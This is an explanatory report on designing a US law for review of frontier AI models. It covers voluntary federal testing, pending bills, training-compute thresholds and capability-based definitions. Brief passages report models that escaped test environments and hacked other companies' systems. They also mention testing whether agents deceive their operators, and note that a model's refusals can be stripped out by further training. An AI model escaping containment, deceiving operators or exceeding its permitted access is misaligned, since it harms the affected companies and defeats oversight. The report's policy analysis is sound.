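# Designing a US Law on Frontier AI Model Review: Covered Models, Penalties for Refusal and Trade Secrets

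## What a model review law is, and where US law stands

A model review law requires developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to let the government, or a government-licensed private reviewer, examine a model. The United States has no such federal law. As of early December 2026, federal agencies examine the most capable American models with the developers' consent. Since September 2025, members of Congress have proposed several bills that would make review mandatory, including two of the most demanding in the first week of December 2026.

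The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that this benchmark moves as models advance. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also building such models. A statute needs a firmer definition, so each bill sets its own criteria. A model that meets them is a covered model, and the statute's duties apply to it.

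A developer makes a model by running a training program on a very large number of chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training, usually written as a power of ten, such as 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model, so developers guard them closely. Deployment means making the model available to others. Internal use means using it inside the developer's own company, for instance to write software. A company can use a model internally long before deploying it, and a legal duty that begins only at deployment does not cover that period.

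### Four kinds of duty

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March, lets its own engineers use it in April and plans to sell access in June. A law could require four things of the company, each more demanding than the last.

The lightest duty is to publish information. The company posts a safety framework, meaning its written rules for managing severe risks, and reports on each new model and on serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws of this type. The original federal FRONTIER Act of July 2026 contains a similar duty. According to the official summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors, a model's transparency report is due at or before deployment, which means June for the company in the example. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic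 risks that arise from internal use, which could bring the date forward to April. However, nobody outside the company examines the model under this duty, so readers depend on the company's own tests.

How much an outside audit adds depends on what the auditor checks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the FRONTIER Act, describes two checks in it. An ordinary third-party auditor certifies that a large developer complies with its own published framework. For the very largest developers, an independent verification organization (IVO), a private reviewer with a government license, also judges whether the framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. A company that follows its own lax rules would pass the auditor's check but could fail the IVO's.

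Under the heavier duty of submission, a company must give a reviewer access to the model itself, and the reviewer tests what it can do. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on the bill, places IVOs in this category and compares their work to a crash test of the product. The Foundation for American Innovation describes IVOs somewhat differently, as assessing a framework, which a reviewer can read without any access to the model. A submission duty alone also leaves the launch decision to the company, which may release the model even after bad test results unless the law gives someone the power to stop it.

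Licensing, or approval before release, bars the company from selling access until the regulator approves the model, so a slow regulator delays the launch even if the model turns out to be harmless. A power to block falls between submission and licensing. The company may launch in June unless the government acts in time to stop it.

Most of the bills combine several of these duties, which is why a description of one as "mandatory testing" tells a developer rather little.

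### The voluntary system

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does most federal testing of models. It tests them by agreement with their developers, who can decline. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created the center. No statute establishes it, so a later secretary could close it. S. 3952, a bill from Sen. Todd Young (R-Ind.), would establish the center by statute, but the testing standards it directs the center to develop would be voluntary.

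President Donald Trump added a second channel on June 2, 2026, with an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop benchmarks to determine which models qualify, then write a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers can submit those models up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners", a group of early users that the developers can choose together with the agencies. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

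The third piece is an accord that the White House reached with AI companies on September 29. It is nonbinding, so a company that fails to keep it breaks no law. A White House task force oversees it and formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3, the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They are to hire external safety auditors by December 31, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January.

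One part of the system may have become mandatory. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated news summary and a weak source, describes an October 9 announcement that required AI companies to report security incidents, with unclear penalties. Even if that is accurate, reporting an incident is a much smaller obligation than submitting a model.

### Is the voluntary system a license in disguise?

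The Center for American Progress argues that the government's recent steps together amount to licensing, though it concedes that no single step does. In its view, the executive branch now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It points to a sequence of events that began in April, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had unusually strong hacking abilities. On June 12, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later OpenAI previewed its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited start, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the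 administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

The administration says the opposite. A clause in the June order provides that nothing in the relevant section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Trump had postponed the signing in May, saying he did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China.

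Both accounts can be true. The clause limits what one section of one order authorizes. It does not limit the Commerce Department's separate powers over exports, which it used to take Anthropic's models off the market. The case for de facto licensing is weaker on motive. OpenAI plainly accepted a delay it did not want, but the claim that it did so for fear of being treated like Anthropic is inferred from the timing. A developer planning a launch would still be unwise to ignore that timing.

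The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the government having this power without published rules. In its hypothetical example, officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, as a trusted partner, and refuse the same access to the Democratic National Committee. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but also to restrain the government through mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

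### The bills

Congress has passed few AI laws of any kind. As of August 3, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexually exploitative images. The main proposals on frontier models stood as follows in early December.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Main duty | Reviewer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
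| S. 2938 | Sens. Hawley (R-Mo.), Blumenthal (D-Conn.) and Blackburn (R-Tenn.) | September 2025 | Submit the model for testing | Energy Department | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Reps. Obernolte (R-Calif.), Trahan (D-Mass.), Franklin (R-Fla.) and others | July 23, 2026 | Publish information; undergo audit and verification | Third-party auditors and IVOs | Introduced |
| Cantwell framework | Sen. Cantwell (D-Wash.) | October 7, 2026 | Publish information; undergo audits and continuous testing | Government and third parties | Principles only |
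| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan | November 2026 | Undergo verification; government may block a dangerous model | IVOs | Obernolte has not formally joined |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Beyer (D-Va.), Jacobs (D-Calif.) and Maloy (R-Utah) | Outline November 19, text December 2, 2026 | Submit the model for testing; government may block release | Government evaluators | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff (D-Calif.) | December 3, 2026 | Obtain approval before release | IVOs | Newly introduced |

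Sen. Mark Warner (D-Va.) has two further bills, S. 5061 and a later one for an AI Safety Board.

S. 2938 is the oldest of these and comes closest to simply requiring that models be submitted for review. It would have the Energy Department set up a program of mandatory reviews of advanced systems. Its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

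The FRONTIER Act took a lighter approach. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill was introduced with five original cosponsors and that its duties grow with the size of the developer. Capitol Releases' *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* explains that the bill grew out of an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, and would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports.

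Cantwell's framework has no legislative text. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggests that work on biological or nuclear weapons might need testers with national security expertise, while third parties could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment. The framework leaves enforcement undecided, and the aide mentions both civil and criminal penalties.

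The December texts go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would embed government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal use and release, so in the running example the duty would begin by April. It would also let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which no earlier bill does. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive because it contains no binding federal safety standards. In their view, the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current practice, which is consistent with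 the Center for American Progress's description of that practice as licensing.

The proposals have shifted on state law. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws, but none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare preempts stronger state laws.

That Senate draft came out of private negotiations. It would have created a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks took place against Trump's opposition to regulation, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that month. They had stalled by September 29, the day of the White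 House accord. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz (R-Texas), who was negotiating with Sen. Amy Klobuchar (D-Minn.), told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that "we don’t yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". Any markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait for the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

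Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Cantwell may return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Bills that have not become law lapse when the old Congress ends, so the sponsors of S. 2938, H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act would have to introduce them again. A new bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so if Trump signed it in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately.

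### The case for a binding law, and the case against

Supporters of a review law argue that voluntary commitments are too limited. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations accepted that recent commitments were a step forward, but said they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, and for mandatory independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compares AI to social media, which Congress left companies to regulate themselves, and notes that only legislation can require every company to have independent monitors. This is the hardest point for defenders of the accord to answer, because the accord does not bind developers that never signed it. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also cite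 incidents from 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. A check at the point of sale would come too late to prevent such harm.

Trump objects that a mandatory step before release would delay American developers but not Chinese ones. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this concern. Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as focused on the largest developers and the most advanced models, so that oversight does not undermine American innovation. The length of the delay would depend on the kind of duty. Publication requires days of paperwork, while licensing can hold up a launch indefinitely.

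Some people who are not hostile to regulation raise a more practical objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, warns that the blueprint's central requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A law that requires a test nobody knows how to run would produce certificates of little value. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to the voluntary system, whose auditors are due to start work without those same methods. It is better read as an argument about sequence. Congress could create the duty first and leave the regulator to write the tests, which is roughly what the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act allows for, though that would mean a long wait in a fast-moving field.

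Depending on its text, a binding law could give the government less power than the current voluntary system does. In October *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. That is conceivable because the present system, though vague, has already taken two models off the market.

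### What the text must settle

For the company with the March model, drafters have to decide whether the law covers the model, and whether that depends on the computing power used to train it, its capabilities or the size of the company. They also have to decide whether the duty begins in April or June, and whether the company must provide documents, supervised access or the weights. If the company refuses, a fine may be too small to matter to a firm of its size, and a ban on release does nothing about a model used only internally. The company may also argue in court that the Constitution does not let Congress compel the disclosure. If it complies, people outside the company will learn information that its rivals would pay for, and some of those people may later work for those rivals.

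## Defining covered models by training compute

Under two of the bills, whether the law covers the company's March model depends mainly on training compute. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, 2025) and the US House of Representatives' original *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both cover a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company's revenue and spending then determine how many duties it has.

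*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a compute threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares a quantity with a fixed value, and anyone above that value faces more scrutiny. Legislators worry about models that could help someone build a weapon, and they use compute as a stand-in because developers can measure it. The report treats this as a necessary compromise between what a law is meant to address and what officials can measure.

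### Where the number came from

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, brought the figure into American policy by requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump later revoked the order, but the figure remained in use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in largely the same way as the June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, which also uses 10^26. The European Union presumes systemic risk at a lower threshold, 10^25, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, included a threshold of $100 million in training costs.

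S. 2938 contains no explanation of its compute threshold. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, describes the threshold as deliberately high, so that it covers frontier models but not routine commercial AI. The history fits that account, since no known model had reached the threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's executive order when it was issued. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of that threshold. The first model in Epoch's data to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

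Later drafters seem mostly to have copied the threshold of 10^26 operations. By July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described it as the standard that had emerged for additional scrutiny. Copying it is practical because a company that already counts its operations for California can reuse the count for a federal law. But the threshold was set in 2023 above the training compute of the largest models, and the largest models in 2026 have passed it, so it no longer covers only future models.

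### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. It needs to know how many parameters the model will have, meaning the individual numbers that make up its weights, and how many tokens it will train on. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The standard estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

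Suppose the March model has 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) and trained on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13). Then C ≈ 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25, which is 4 percent under the threshold. The formula is an approximation, but it works well on real cases. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25, the figure Epoch AI lists. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N is the number of parameters used per token, and the total parameter count can be misleading.

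The company can check the result against its hardware. If it trains on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second and finishes the planned run in about 139 days. If the run continued, it would cross 10^26 operations on day 145.

After the long first run, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on a smaller set of selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the company uses another 5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26, which puts the model 1 percent over the threshold.

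### Which operations count

Legally, the model has also crossed the line only if the statute adds the two runs together, as the FRONTIER Act does. The Act counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Without those words, a company could stop pretraining at 9.9 × 10^25 and move as much work as it liked into later stages. That would be a large gap, because developers now rely on reinforcement learning for much of their models' skill at reasoning.

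The June draft, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), counted later training that a model's developer applied "to such model". The July bill refers to changes applied to "a preceding foundation model", which deals better with a series of versions. Under this wording, a developer that builds version 2 by training version 1 further cannot easily argue that version 2 is a new model whose compute count starts at zero.

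Two gaps remain in the July text. The first is that it doesn't say explicitly whether the computing used to generate text during reinforcement learning counts toward the total. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from every generated token once, a quarter of the 5 × 10^24 operations went into generation. Without that quarter, the total is 9.975 × 10^25, which puts the model back under the threshold. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning probably includes generation, since reinforcement learning can't happen without it, but one more clause would settle the matter so that a model's legal status doesn't depend on a probable reading.

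The other gap is in the phrase "substantial modification". The bill defines it as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, and such changes use little compute. Some compute-heavy work has no clear place in the list. For example, a developer might resume pretraining on trillions of new tokens, which many engineers would not call fine-tuning. The definition is also circular here, because it applies only to a frontier model, and a model at 9.6 × 10^25 is not yet one. A regulator could argue that resumed pretraining belongs to the original run, but the drafters could have written "any further training" instead.

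S. 2938 covers a system that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations and has no provision on later training. The Energy Department could argue that reinforcement learning is training in the ordinary sense of the word, while the company could answer that the phrase means only the run that created the system. The department has the better argument, but a developer 1 percent over the threshold would have good reason to contest the point in court.

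The Senate bill defines computing power to include resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" models. Read literally, this might count operations performed for customers towards the threshold. The March model uses about 8 × 10^11 operations to generate one token, so after pretraining, only 5 trillion tokens of ordinary use would bring it to 10^26 operations and make it a covered model. The words "trained using" weigh heavily against this reading, and deleting "deploy" and "run" would remove the ambiguity.

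The bills also differ on which kinds of model they cover. The FRONTIER Act covers only foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. S. 2938 covers any AI system above the compute threshold, including a specialized biology model trained with that much compute. This difference had no practical effect in mid-2025. Epoch AI looked for biology, audio and game-playing models above even 10^25 operations and found none publicly disclosed.

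### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models that Epoch believes took at least 10^25 operations to train. Only two have estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch marks the Claude Opus 4 estimate as speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so that model may have been below 10^26. Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate because their developers disclosed too little.

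The best available figure for late 2026 is a projection from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which extrapolated trends in investment, hardware and the number of models released each year. Its median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The median forecast for 2030 was more than 200. Epoch concludes that a regulator using a fixed threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

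A statute might cover more models than Epoch counts. Epoch counts a base model and all models built on it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a single entry. Under the FRONTIER Act, each fine-tuned version above the compute threshold could be a separate frontier model.

No one outside the companies knows how far above the threshold the largest models now are. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Yet the largest known training run that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. If the trend had continued, the largest runs would now be near 5 × 10^27, or fifty times the threshold. Either growth has slowed or developers have stopped disclosing the figures. With a reporting duty, the government could find out which, and that is a modest argument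 for having one.

### What the measure does well

Compute has an advantage that is hard to replace, because the company knows the figure early. Testing what a model can do requires a model, but the March company could have told a regulator the previous autumn that its run would end near 10^26. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute thresholds because they are objective and let governments intervene early. The FRONTIER Act partly uses this advantage by defining a frontier developer to include a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, so a company can acquire that status before the model is finished.

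A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* points out that only a few companies can carry out training runs of this size, and only once or twice a year. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on a small model can tell without legal advice that it is far below 10^26 operations.

Training compute roughly tracks capability. Epoch AI finds a clear link between training compute and scores on benchmarks, the standardized tests of models, and uses that link to estimate compute when developers don't disclose it. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is accurate enough for research but far too imprecise to determine whether a company that used 9.6 × 10^25 operations has broken the law.

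The academic debate over compute thresholds took shape in 2024. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended training compute as an initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but warned against using it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker replied in effect, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the relationship between compute and risk was too unstable for a fixed number to work. Developments since then have strengthened Hooker's objection, but the case for a filter remains. *Beyond Training* (2026) still accepts compute thresholds as a useful first screen, but denies that they can govern what happens after training.

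### How a dangerous model can stay under the line

The same capability takes less compute each year, because researchers find better training methods and better data. Suppose efficiency triples annually. A capability that requires 10^26 operations today will require:

- 10^26 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 after one year
- 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 after two years
- 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 after three years

If lawmakers chose 10^26 operations because models trained with that much compute can be dangerous, then after two years a developer could build an equally dangerous model with a ninth of the compute, without being covered by the law. Compute is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI reports that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Combined with the threefold annual drop in the compute required, this cuts the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 4.5 a year. A model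 that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $22 million in a year and $5 million in two, so many more organizations could build it.

Model size corresponds only loosely to ability. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' improvements in method. Those improvements come from experiments, and the big companies use a great deal of compute on them. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention experimental runs, so a company could use far more than 10^26 operations learning how to train a model efficiently and then train it with fewer than 10^26.

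Distillation is a more direct route. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student picks up part of the teacher's ability. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of those answers takes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^24 operations, about 3 percent of the threshold. The student has its own weights and is not a fine-tuned copy of the teacher, so the FRONTIER Act's rule about later training does not obviously add the teacher's compute to the student's total. A teacher the size of the March model would need about 8 × 10^24 operations to generate the answers. Counting those as well would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, about 11 percent of the threshold.

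*Beyond Training* reports four further techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for building a frontier-level model under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model into a larger one, or use unusually heavy computation when running the model. If the developer did the earlier training itself, the FRONTIER Act's cumulative count helps against fine-tuning and perhaps against expansion. The count does not address heavy computation when the model is run.

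Computation at the time of use, called inference, can replace some training because a model may answer better when it works longer. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or produce hundreds of answers from which a program selects the best. *Beyond Training* estimates that extra inference could reduce the training needed for a capability by a factor of 100, for example from 10^26 operations to 10^24. That ratio will not hold for every task, and the user must pay for the extra computation with every question. The expense would deter someone who wants a million answers much more than it would deter someone who needs a single working design for a weapon, which is the case a review law most needs to cover.

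A company may also fail to report a run, or report it wrongly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that reported compute is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Outside estimates are too imprecise to replace such a check. In *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI rates its most confident records as accurate within a factor of three. For the March model before its reinforcement learning, that means a range from 3.2 × 10^25 to 2.9 × 10^26, with the threshold in the middle.

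A regulator could monitor the chips used for training instead. Executive Order 14110 also required cloud providers to report on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with very fast internal networking. At full speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in under 12 days, and at 40 percent of full speed, in 29 days. With a list of those clusters, an official would know where a covered model could be trained, even if its developer reported nothing. S. 2938 directs the Energy Secretary to give Congress proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, but it does not order the monitoring itself.

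### Who may change the number

Someone needs the power to revise a threshold that goes out of date this quickly. The FRONTIER Act gives that power to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold. The Under Secretary must review it at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the reasons. A new threshold takes effect no earlier than 180 days after the final rule. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office also describes only a power to increase the threshold.

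The criteria in the same subsection do not fit a power that only allows increases. The Under Secretary must set the threshold at the level best calculated to include the models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Suppose Congress enacts the bill in March 2027, when a certain dangerous capability requires 10^26 operations. By the first review deadline, in March 2029, the capability requires 1.1 × 10^25. The criteria would then support a threshold about nine times lower. If the Under Secretary lowered the threshold, any newly covered developer could sue on the plain meaning of "increase", and would probably win. The Under Secretary can therefore treat efficiency gains only as a reason to leave the threshold unchanged.

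An increase might also be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and later regretted it, going back would be a decrease. The government could argue that under federal administrative law the power to make a rule includes the power to repeal it, and that repeal would restore the number in the statute. That argument is reasonable but untested on this text. A smaller flaw is that the text refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", although section 2 has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The twelfth paragraph defines a frontier model and l is the twelfth letter, so a court could work out what the drafters meant.

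There is a case for allowing the Under Secretary to raise the threshold but not lower it. Developers training models below 10^26 operations would know that only a vote in Congress could bring them under the law, which matters to a company deciding whether to invest in a larger model. The Under Secretary could also respond if, as Epoch AI projects, more than 200 models pass the threshold by 2030 and many of them are unremarkable by then. But raising the threshold only helps when the law covers too many models. Gains in training efficiency also cause it to cover too few, and the Under Secretary can only fix that by asking Congress for a new law.

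S. 2938 allows a much broader change but makes it much harder to achieve. The Energy Secretary may propose an entirely new definition, which could lower the compute threshold or drop compute altogether. The new definition takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. S. 2938 provides no fast track for that resolution, which follows the same path as an ordinary bill, so the Secretary can do little more than make a formal suggestion. This is in tension with another part of the bill, which calls for a plan from the Secretary to keep regulation effective as algorithms become more efficient.

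The Future of Privacy Forum explains that, under the June draft, the director of CAISI would have made annual recommendations from January 2028 on whether to update key definitions, much as California's SB 53 provides. The director could have recommended lowering or raising the threshold, but someone else would have had to make the change. In Europe, the Commission can amend the threshold through delegated acts, without a vote of the full Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites this as a model of the quick revision it recommends.

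The simplest repair to the FRONTIER Act would be to let the Under Secretary "increase or decrease" the threshold. But lowering it to keep pace with two years of progress would cover older models such as the original GPT-4, which in 2026 is no longer generally regarded as a frontier danger. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models estimated at or above 10^25 operations, 11 of them above 3.3 × 10^25. A model trained in 2029 with the same 2.1 × 10^25 operations as GPT-4 could be far more capable, and no single compute threshold can cover the new model and exclude the old one, so a lower threshold would have to apply only to models trained after a certain date. The bill already offers some protection for older models, because a new threshold affects only obligations that arise after it takes effect, but an old model could still come under the law when its developer next modified it.

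## Defining covered models by capability or risk

A statute can also define covered models by what they can do. The law would then cover a model that is good at breaking into computers, even if it took little computation to train, and exclude a large but harmless one. This definition is closer to legislators' concerns than a computation threshold, but it is much harder to apply because nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has built and tested it.

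Sen. Warner's bill, S. 5061, defines covered models by capability alone. In the text he posted, the bill, titled the US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines a frontier model as an AI model, or a system that combines several, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at certain tasks, namely those that carry a serious risk for the country's security, its economic security, or people's health or safety. A company that provides such a model must give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to it at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The company must also register the model with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

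### S. 5061, phrase by phrase

Most of this wording comes from Biden's Executive Order 14110, which used it to define a "dual-use foundation model". The wording covers a good deal more in S. 5061, which lacks the order's limits. The order applied only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. It covered a harmless model only if someone could "easily" modify it into a dangerous one. It also gave examples of dangers, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.

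The words about combined systems cover products in which several models divide the work. One model might plan an attack on a network while a second writes the code and a third checks whether the attack succeeded. Each could be harmless alone, so a law that applied only to single models would miss the product. But the words also cover a start-up that builds a powerful security tool from two models it rents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill would require the start-up to provide access to the model weights, which it does not have.

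"Exhibits" refers to what the model does, in use or in a test. Alone, it might leave out many commercial models, because developers train them to refuse requests for help with hacking or weapons. "Could be modified to exhibit" rightly covers those models too, because someone who holds the weights can often remove the refusals with a little further training. But the phrase sets no limit on the amount of modification. With enough extra training, an engineer could make almost any language model good at hacking, at a cost close to that of building a new one. Restoring Biden's "easily" would help, but a numerical limit would be firmer, such as modification that takes less than 1 percent of the model's original training compute.

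"High levels of performance" could mean better than an amateur, as good as an expert, or level with the best existing model. The bill leaves this to a new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST, whose members would include agency appointees and outside experts, some of them from AI companies. The Board must develop technical evaluations to determine which capabilities count. Delegating this is sensible, since Congress cannot write a good hacking test into a statute. However, the bill sets no deadline for the evaluations, and the definition does not refer to the Board's findings. A company whose model scored below the Board's threshold could argue strongly that the law does not cover it, but could not be certain. The access duty also has no start date, so it would presumably apply from enactment, while the Board need not hold its first meeting until 120 days later.

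The word "tasks" brings ordinary models into the definition, because the serious risk attaches to the task rather than to the model. Driving a 40-ton truck on a highway poses a serious risk to public safety, so the definition, read literally, covers a self-driving model that does it at a high level. The better the model drives, the more clearly it is covered. The same is true of models that set radiation doses or balance a power grid.

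A judge would probably resist reading the law to cover a truck's steering model, which nobody would ordinarily call a frontier model. In Bond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply a chemical weapons law to a woman who had spread irritants on a doorknob to injure her husband's lover, partly because people would not ordinarily describe that as a chemical weapon. Still, a short list of dangerous tasks would settle the matter without a lawsuit.

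### Testing a model to learn whether the law requires a test

Suppose the company with the March model plans to start selling it on June 15. Under S. 5061, it must give the NSA access by May 25, but only if the model performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk. The most reliable way to find out is the kind of test the NSA could run once it had access, so the company needs the result of the review to know whether it must submit to the review.

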